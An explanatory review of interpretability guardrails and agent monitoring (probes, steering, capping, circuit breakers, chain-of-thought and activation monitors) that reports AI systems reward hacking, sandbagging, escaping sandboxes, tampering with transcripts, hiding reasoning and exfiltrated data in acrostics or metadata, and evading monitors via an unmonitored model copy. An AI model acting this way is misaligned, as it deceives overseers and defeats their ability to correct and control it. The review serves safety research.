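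The swap test performed best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On familiar data, an ordinary probe scored higher on the price question (0.955 against 0.907), so testing only on such data would have favoured the method that generalised worse.

Another comparison changes only where the probe is placed. On the question of who receives something, in a different language, a probe on the last token scored 0.607, while the same kind of probe scored 0.806 when placed where the swaps had located the mechanism. Both probes used the model's activations, so this is good evidence that understanding the mechanism can improve on access alone.

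The advantage was smaller when the researchers knew less about the mechanism. For exam questions on law, algebra and dozens of other subjects, they knew only how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Moving the probe did not help on these questions, and the swap test did slightly worse than the model's own confidence on familiar ones.

These tasks also differ considerably from judging safety. Each has a correct answer, and people could write down a plausible method for reaching it before looking inside the model. No comparable method exists for deciding whether a request is harmful, as the DeepMind researchers found when they tried to explain their own results. The tests also didn't include an attacker trying to make the model produce a wrong answer while keeping the expected mechanism intact. The swap test needs a separate run for every familiar question it uses, so checking all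 traffic this way would need far more computation than using a probe. It might be more practical as a warning that a model is operating outside the conditions under which people tested its guardrail.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority because of their own test and other groups' disappointing results when using autoencoders for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering. The few successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks. The researchers still thought autoencoders were useful for exploring data and suggesting hypotheses, but argued that a major advance should by then have beaten simple methods more clearly.

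In December 2025 the DeepMind team extended this reasoning to its whole programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team would move away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller, measurable problems that stand in for the real ones. The paper recommends starting with prompting, probes, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when those fail.

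*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness (a model's representation that it is being tested) in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already stopped expecting a full account of how models work. Wiblin's summary of his view, after an interview in July 2025, was that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to help if other safeguards cover the rest.

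Critics of the change doubt that short-term results reliably show which research will matter. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares the search for mechanisms to the work of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, argues that interpretability methods have drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, so judging both on the same benchmarks will favour whatever scores well, even if it explains nothing. These arguments support funding some basic research, but they don't justify putting an unproven method in a guardrail.

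Marks argues that a model might report either what it believes or what it expects a person to believe, and that the two may coincide in every example people can label. More behavioural data of the same kind would not show which one the model reports, but knowledge of the mechanism might. One of the DeepMind researchers also thinks that questions about models that people can now answer from text alone may become harder to answer that way. Marks does not think interpretability has to give a complete account of a model to be useful. He expects that if it is ever going to be useful, rough and partial versions should already be useful.

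Huang and colleagues' results partly support both sides. The more often their swaps produced the predicted answers, the better they could generally tell correct answers from wrong ones, so improving the account of the mechanism made it more useful. But this improvement stopped once nearly all the swaps worked. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but were little help in predicting whether it would be right, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

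## Guardrails that alter the model's activations

Probes and rules such as GAVEL's detect misuse, but a separate step must then block the answer. Engineers can instead steer the model, changing its activations as it runs to make a harmful answer less likely.

### Adding a direction and capping

Steering usually starts with a direction, v. This can be the difference of averages that also serves as a simple probe, for example the average activation on dishonest answers minus the average on honest ones. Researchers often scale v to a length of 1. The simplest intervention then adds a fixed multiple of v to the activation h at every token:

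new h = h + s × v

To compare directions fairly, Bajwa and Poesio scaled steering strength so that a value of 1 moved the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. They also found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection, so a developer can't assume that the best layer for a probe is also the best for steering.

A fixed addition changes every token, including those that need no correction. Capping acts only when the component of the activation along v, which is h · v if v has length 1, falls below a floor τ:

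new h = h + max(0, τ − h · v) × v

Suppose the floor is 1.0. If the component is 0.4, capping adds 0.6v to raise it to 1.0. If the component is 1.5, capping changes nothing, whereas a fixed addition of 0.6v would raise it to 2.1. When v points towards something developers want less of, they can use a ceiling instead of a floor.

### How researchers found the Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used capping to keep models in their usual role of helpful assistant. They listed 275 characters, including consultants, bards and ghosts, and had a language model write five system prompts for each. With each prompt, the model under study answered 240 questions, giving 1,200 answers per character. They discarded answers in which the model hadn't played the character, and averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector per character.

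They then looked for the direction along which these vectors varied most. In all three open models they studied, it ran from fantastical characters to consultants and reviewers, and the model's default persona was close to the consultant end. They defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activation when the model answers as itself minus the average over all the characters it fully played.

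This axis was built without labels for harm, so Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position on it would predict harmful answers. They created 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played some role, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model went on to give harmful answers. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, but distance from it was a poor guide to which characters were dangerous. The demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although the two were about equally far from the assistant end.

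Models also moved away from the assistant end when nobody was attacking them. In simulated conversations, they moved most when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature, and least when users wanted help with code. A model's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the movement was less gradual than Lu and colleagues' term for it, "persona drift", suggests. The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

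### What capping achieved

The main test used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to go along with a harmful request. Without protection, the three models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of these prompts. The rate was at most 4.5% when the harmful questions came without an assigned role.

Lu and colleagues tried capping on two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once, eight in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

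A 60% reduction from such high rates still leaves a quarter to a third of these jailbreaks working. Anthropic's first weapons filter, which read only text, let a far smaller share through, though the attacks and the model were different. Lu and colleagues compared capping only with an unprotected model, so their results don't show whether it works better than a text filter or a cautionary system prompt.

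They also tried many ranges of layers and four heights for the floor, and picked the combination that scored best on the same jailbreaks and ability tests that they report. With 1,100 prompts, this choice probably inflated the results by only a few percentage points. A bigger concern is that every jailbreak prompt gave the model a role, which is what the axis measures. An attack disguised as routine programming might never move the model's activations below the floor.

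Outside this set, the researchers tested capping only by replaying a handful of conversations with it switched on. In one, Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the same messages as signs of serious distress. In another, Qwen had encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind and whose family was worried. With capping, its replies were more measured and suggested healthier behaviour. These conversations illustrate what capping can do, but are too few to measure how often it works.

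It is also uncertain how much capping worsens answers for ordinary users. The researchers set the floor at about the average for the model's normal answers, so capping probably changes many harmless answers slightly. None of the four ability tests measures over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) or the quality of fiction. Requests for a distinctive authorial voice were among those that moved models away from the assistant end, so capping may harm creative writing most.

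A floor that suits English may not suit other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen in 31 languages. In all 30 other languages, the model's default state was below the English floor, so capping would alter its ordinary answers. The shift would be largest for languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured positions but did not apply the cap, so nobody yet knows how much worse those answers would be.

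The direction transferred between languages better than the floor did. Yoo and colleagues made fixed additions to the model's activations to push it away from the assistant end of the axis in nine languages. Using each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis, even though the Swahili axis had a cosine similarity of just 0.378 with the English one (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

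### Capping compared with written instructions

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared steering with a prompt. They studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing what the user wanted. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated on 27% of these problems and solved 75% of the original, uncorrupted ones.

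The researchers found a direction in the model's activations by comparing reasoning in which the model decided to cheat with reasoning in which it declined to. Capping the component along that direction cut cheating to 3% or less, with no significant change in the share of original problems solved. But adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt cut cheating to 2%.

The best result came from a vector trained to make honest continuations more likely and cheating ones less likely, rather than one computed by subtracting averages. When the researchers added it at every token, cheating fell to 0% and the model solved 82% of the original problems.

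Meek and colleagues expect written instructions to become less effective in long tasks, where software may summarise or drop earlier text, and warn that a hostile prompt could undo most of the instructions' benefit. These are good reasons to want a second safeguard. But on the main test, capping did no better than a page of written instructions, which requires no access to the model's activations. The study also covers only one model.

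Meek and colleagues also tested steering on tasks that didn't involve programming, where they needed new thresholds because the activations were distributed differently. They chose these thresholds using 91 of 400 examples and measured results on the other 309. Steering still reduced reward hacking on those 309, which is better evidence than a result on the examples used for tuning.

### Steering a model while it trains

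In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for single traits, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can build a persona vector from a short description of the trait. Developers can subtract the vector while the model is in use. They can also add it during training, which is called preventative steering.

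Engineers can keep a model from learning a bad trait by adding a vector for that trait to the model's activations during training. Suppose that training on some bad data would raise a model's "evil" component from 0 to 2. If engineers add 2 to that component throughout training, the model can already fit the data's malicious tone, so training does little to build the trait into the weights. When the engineers stop adding the vector, the component falls back to about 0.

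In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful medical or legal advice, among other data, then asked it general questions.

The researchers compared the vector with methods that change only the training text. One was inoculation prompting, which applies the same idea in words. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaving it out after training. Another method was to mix in 5% ordinary, harmless conversations. The researchers chose these either at random or by selecting answers to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability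 than the original model did.

| Defence during training | Misaligned answers after medical data | Misaligned answers after legal data | Maths accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 25.29% | 90.66% |
| Adding an "evil" vector | 0.17% | 1.00% | 38.33% |
| Inoculation prompt | 9.75% | 16.46% | 91.00% |
| Random harmless conversations | 4.42% | 2.33% | 91.30% |
| Selected harmless conversations | 1.48% | 0.79% | not tested |

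Across four kinds of bad data, the vector removed an average of 96.6% of the misaligned answers, and the selected conversations removed 94.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap is weak evidence that the vector works better.

The last column comes from a separate experiment on a smaller model trained by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted maths problems and received rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy before training was 66%. Training with the vector at full strength made it much worse, and at a fifth of that strength it learned nothing. This may be because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which the vector distorts. The vector did not cause this damage in ordinary training on examples. A model learning to answer questions in Faroese scored 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it.

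The text-based alternatives have weaknesses too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated models can still behave badly in certain contexts. Putting the inoculation prompt back sometimes made the bad trait stronger than in a model trained without the prompt. The paper also notes that developers don't commonly use preventative steering when training the models they release.

### Side effects on refusals

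Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering partly because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method also left refusals unchanged. They trained three open models on data that encouraged either hallucination or sycophancy, while adding the corresponding vector at various strengths.

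The hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of harmful requests from HarmBench without the vector, but only 4.4% at the highest strength. On all three models, the hallucination score stayed at 70% or above. This side effect is welcome, but part of it may only undo damage from the training data. Before any steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data.

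The sycophancy vector's effect on safety varied between tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on the unsafe questions in XSTest. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance showed no overall change on HarmBench but rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. MMLU scores moved by about two points at most in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these changes. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and give no confidence intervals, which makes the smaller changes hard to interpret.

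Steering can have side effects beyond refusals. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, with carelessness rising about 18% as much as nervousness. The paper treats this effect as small and predictable, which is reasonable for a chatbot's personality. A guardrail developer would need to check many more traits, since nobody knows in advance which ones a steering direction will change.

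### Circuit breakers

Steering and capping act on a running model. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had earlier used activations to change the model permanently. They trained it on harmful texts and ordinary ones, comparing its activations on each text with those of the original model. In simplified form, training minimised:

loss = a × max(0, cosine(new, old)) on harmful text + b × |new − old| on ordinary text

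The first term pushes the activations for harmful text to be at right angles to the original ones. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. If the training works, a model that begins a harmful answer can't continue it coherently, whatever the prompt was. Zou and colleagues therefore hoped to stop new attacks.

In the first tests, training with circuit breakers cut Mistral-7B's compliance with harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8%, averaged over ten test conditions. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to refuse under a known attack, reduced compliance to 31.7%. It also lowered a score for conversation quality from 7.6 to 6.0, while circuit breakers left that score at 7.5. In a model that also reads images, a safety prompt gave no protection against doctored pictures, but circuit breakers cut compliance by 84%.

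Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data, and set the thresholds so that the probes refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breakers did. The table shows averages over five of the conditions.

| Protection | Mistral-7B: over-refusal | Mistral-7B: harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original refusal training | 2.0% | 80.6% | 2.2% | 32.6% |
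| With a linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural network as probe | 3.6% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 3.4% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers did better than the probes, even though the attackers did not try to evade the probes. On Llama, however, they nearly tripled the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests, to 6.2%. The claim that circuit breakers barely degrade the model therefore holds only for ability tests.

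Protection also depended on which harms the training data covered. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the model resisted attacks in similar categories much better than in distant ones. They tested only single exchanges. Later in 2024, Schwinn broke the protected models every time with a modified version of one of the original attacks, and concluded in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the claims of robustness may have been too strong.

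Circuit breakers are more practical than capping because, once training is finished, the model runs on ordinary software with no extra computation. Capping has to intervene in several layers at every token, so whoever runs the model must build it into their software, and a customer who only sends and receives text can't add it. Lu and colleagues describe bringing capping into commercial use as an unsolved problem.

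### What an intervention shows about the mechanism

Steering, like the activation swaps of Huang and colleagues, can show that part of the activations influences a model's behaviour, which a probe alone can't. Lu and colleagues found that pushing models towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers, while pushing the other way slightly increased them. This is better evidence of influence than the correlation alone. Auditors use the same reasoning when they steer a model to test for evaluation awareness. Knowing where a model represents refusal also helps people who want to remove it.

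A successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the whole mechanism, or even that they understand the part they changed. Meek and colleagues used a tool that lists the words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. For the direction built from averages, the list included relevant words such as "trick" and "disguise". The trained vector worked best, stopping cheating completely, but its list was mostly numerals, punctuation and unrelated words, which did little to explain how it worked.

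A failed search also does not prove that a model has no direction for a trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard method found no usable persona vector, although a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model worked. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the assistant persona may not lie along a straight line in the activations, or may exist only in the weights.

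*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows that steering can restore a model's honesty while leaving much of its other misaligned behaviour in place. The paper trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. It then used two methods to steer the model towards honesty, using a direction from the original model. The honesty score rose to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with the other, well above its original level. The rate of misaligned answers fell only to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively, and a test of honesty alone would have missed this remaining misalignment.

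## Monitoring agents through their written reasoning or their activations

An agent that runs code and uses other software can do harm over many steps, even when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Developers therefore monitor agents as they work, so they can stop a run or investigate it afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The monitor is usually another language model that reads a record of the agent's work. A probe that reads the agent's activations could supplement or replace this monitor.

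### Why developers read an agent's reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three kinds of text monitor. A reasoning-only monitor receives the inputs and the agent's chain of thought. An action-only monitor receives the inputs, the tool calls, their results and the final output. A full-context monitor, the kind OpenAI uses in production, receives both the reasoning and the actions.

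Monitoring a model's chain of thought is a behaviour-based method, because the model outputs its reasoning token by token, just as it outputs an answer. The written reasoning may also leave out things that influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications. Zaman and Srivastava have since argued that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, other measures classified as faithful more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint.

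Monitoring a model's written reasoning is still useful because actions can be ambiguous. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its wrong answers look the same whether it lacks the knowledge or is sandbagging, but its reasoning may mention a plan to fail. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere, called this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for safety, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

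Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built tests to measure how much the reasoning helps. Some add a hint and ask the monitor whether it changed the agent's answer. Others use problems with few possible solutions and ask which steps the agent took, or set coding tasks where researchers can check independently whether the agent cheated. The score combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases caught) × (share of negative cases cleared)

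A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the agent's reasoning did better than those that read only its actions, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Access to the reasoning also helped a weaker model monitor a stronger one, which matters because a developer's newest agent may be more capable than any model available to monitor it.

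### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, adds that agents involved tried to tamper with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. A monitor that relies on transcripts therefore needs a copy that the agent can't edit.

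OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident while engineers strengthened isolation and network controls and expanded monitoring. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it was monitoring all of the model's internal tool use, including during training and evaluations, with a system that can page staff who can stop a run. OpenAI also added monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, which it says takes significant compute.

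Other tests that summer had already shown that agents can misbehave without writing about it. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and that all five cheated, often without reasoning about it in their chain of thought. When asked afterwards, they both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. One model, given a task that a setup error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

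### GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning

The Astra system card reports a substantial fall in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. That reasoning could be less useful to a monitor if the model can follow instructions about what to write in it, or can solve hard problems without writing any.

OpenAI measured the first with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. One instruction was to think about anything except the trivia question being asked. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, wrote about the instruction and the question before answering.

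For the second ability, AISI measured the difficulty of competition maths problems that a model can solve half the time without written reasoning. It expressed difficulty as the time a person would need.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (OpenAI, 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Follows instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
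| Difficulty of maths solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5 Thinking scored only 1.7% on the test in the first row. AISI warned that its maths estimate might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. A later AISI report gave about 40 minutes for Astra and at most 6 minutes for models tested before it, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). The two sets of figures differ, but both show a large increase.

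The change was quick. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes results from March 2026, in which GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's. OpenAI found the result encouraging at the time. The accompanying study also found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made reasoning much less controllable, whereas Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning.

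OpenAI is fairly confident that grading did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and it does not attribute the model's increased control over that reasoning to its architecture. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can both increase control. Better initial training on text and some architectural changes help models work without written reasoning. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

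Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor when nobody told it to hide anything. On the tests from Guan and colleagues, its reasoning-only score was below Sol's at most lengths, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote at length, but on some tests Astra still gave plausible reasons that concealed what had influenced its answer. On coding tasks that it could complete only by cheating, Astra tended to describe the workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint.

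Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but part of that gain is misleading. In one test, both models stole the same confidential figures while preparing a conference summary, and Astra scored higher because it was worse at hiding the theft. It usually put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata.

### What a full-context monitor catches

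Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions together still works well against many kinds of sabotage. OpenAI told Astra to complete ordinary coding tasks while secretly doing something harmful, such as disabling monitoring or transferring protected model weights. OpenAI then removed the secret instructions from the record before showing it to the monitor. Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the reasoning, but it almost never evaded a sensitive full-context monitor designed for the test.

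OpenAI's production system, which also has to rate how urgent each alert is, did less well. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest-priority alert, which pages the security team. In one case, it also evaded a specialised full-context monitor. It sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented this as a narrow, permitted test alongside real benchmark work.

In another experiment, researchers asked Astra to attack a decoy server. When they didn't mention monitoring, the reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack. When they told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. In some successful attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. A full-context monitor still caught all of them because the actions were incriminating enough.

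OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide reasoning it needed. The model had to solve a maths problem during a software task and conceal the answer in its code. The researchers chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. The full-context monitor detected the hidden maths every time. OpenAI therefore thinks evasion is mostly limited to tasks that Astra can do without written reasoning.

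A model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by choosing a wrong answer without writing anything. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Sol and Astra both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to do badly. A monitor looking for sandbagging in the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's when Astra had instructions to evade detection. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which read the full record, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

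Most of these tests asked the model to evade monitors, so they measure whether it can, not how often it would unprompted. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. This suggests that Astra behaves better, but the comparison relies on a kind of monitor that Astra is better at evading.

Giving a monitor more text can also make it miss more violations. In an AISI security simulation, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, missed 19% of violations by GPT-6 Astra when it read only the record of actions, but 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. Exame notes that OpenAI's published report gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The reasoning may have made the violations seem acceptable, or the monitor may have shared the agent's blind spots, since both came from one family of models. A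 developer would need to test each combination of agent, monitor and text.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the wider trend

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also shows a difference between what a model can hide and how often it misbehaves. According to the system card, as quoted in Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, the model was better at concealment than earlier Claude models on several evaluations, especially when overseers couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic says it still expects to detect harmful actions when the stakes are high, because the model's absolute performance on its new tests of covert action was low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees for now, but worries that judging each model by its difference from the last could lead people to keep relying on a safety argument after it has stopped being credible.

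Mythos 5.2 was also less likely than its predecessors to break out of its test environment. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach), and an agent could complete most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

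AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with safeguards switched off, could escape simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions. In the least protected sandbox, it succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs there. The 45% is more useful for judging the monitor, because an attacker or further training might remove the refusals.

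A more recent model, which AISI identifies only as DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. That is lower than the rate for Mythos 5.2 but more than twice the earlier rate. 凤凰网 reports that the monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. Models also had difficulty keeping specified content out of reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. Long, difficult tasks may therefore remain easier to monitor than short ones.

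In AISI's technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. But the evidence covers several different properties. Astra's reasoning has become less informative, while the sandbox result for Mythos 5.2 concerns a monitor that never saw any reasoning. Probes might help with either problem, but only if they detect something the text doesn't already make obvious.

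### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

Goodfire applied probes to reward hacking, a narrower problem than deception. Its researchers studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

Those rates cover several behaviours. Goodfire describes models recognising that they were in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves. Copying a remembered answer breaks the instructions, but thinking about hidden tests can also be part of honest debugging, so the rates depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. The rates are well above the 27% that Meek and colleagues found, but that study counted only solutions that cheated.

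Goodfire found a direction in the model's activations by applying the difference-of-averages method to simple artificial examples of code. It then searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One concerned computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests instead of in normal use. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into maps and back, which cheated by hiding information in a signal people could barely see. Neither passage resembles the code examples, so the direction seems to represent something broader than a quirk of that code.

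Goodfire concludes that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but this evidence doesn't establish that. The passages describe cheating by somebody else, so a probe might respond whenever an agent reads about cheating or considers it. The probe could then flag an agent that notices a way to exploit a test but decides against it. Developers could check this by comparing runs in which agents discuss the same loophole but only some use it, much as Schwarz paired harmful requests with harmless ones.

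Goodfire says its probes catch reward hacking missed by language models that read the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data. A probe that catches cases these monitors miss can be worth adding even if it is the weaker detector overall, provided it doesn't flag too many honest runs.

Any comparison of probes with text monitors depends on how researchers decide which runs involved cheating. If a careful reader can tell from the transcript, a better text monitor might be able to as well, and the probe's advantage would then be speed or cost. To show that activations contain evidence missing from the text, researchers need cases where they know about the cheating in some other way, for example because they planted the answer that the agent copied.

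Very high rates of cheating make a detector look more precise than it would be where cheating is rare. If a probe catches 90% of cheating runs and flags 5% of honest ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half of all runs involve cheating, but fewer than 2% are correct when 1 run in 1,000 does. The probe could therefore be very useful for filtering a training run in which cheating is common, but nearly useless for alerting a security team to rare cases.

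Goodfire argues for probes partly on cost. It cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. If each were 2,000 tokens long, a second model would have to read nearly a trillion tokens, and agents' transcripts can be much longer. Goodfire calls this approach slow and prohibitively expensive. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra suggests that a large developer can afford to monitor large amounts of text when it considers the risk serious enough. Even so, a probe could select runs for a full-context monitor, in a cascade like Anthropic's weapons filter.

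The company suggests using its probes to pause suspicious runs and to find broken or impossible tasks, which developers could repair before training continues. Repairing a task removes a reason to cheat without rewarding the model for a low probe score. Such rewards can teach a model to evade an internal monitor.

### Where activations could replace missing text

A probe can still run when an agent writes no reasoning, as sometimes happened with Astra in the decoy attacks. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, along with training models to confess. It says that beyond some limit it won't accept further loss of monitorability unless it has new ways to show that a model behaves well outside its training conditions.

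Probes may add little when an agent's actions are conspicuous. *Rogue AI agents*, a blog post by an interpretability researcher, describes an AISI test in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, created fake identities to influence its maintainer, and then tried to hide its actions. Standard security monitoring caught the attempt. The case for reading activations is strongest for sandbagging, where the actions and the reasoning can both look normal. Good labels are also hardest to get for sandbagging, for the same reasons that deception probes are difficult to evaluate.

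Reading activations also requires more access than reading text, and outside testers sometimes lack even the text. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. OpenAI later asked AISI to temporarily use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning. AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. To use its own probes, an outside body would need the developer to provide the model's activations or run the probes for it.

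## Audits before release, with and without the internals

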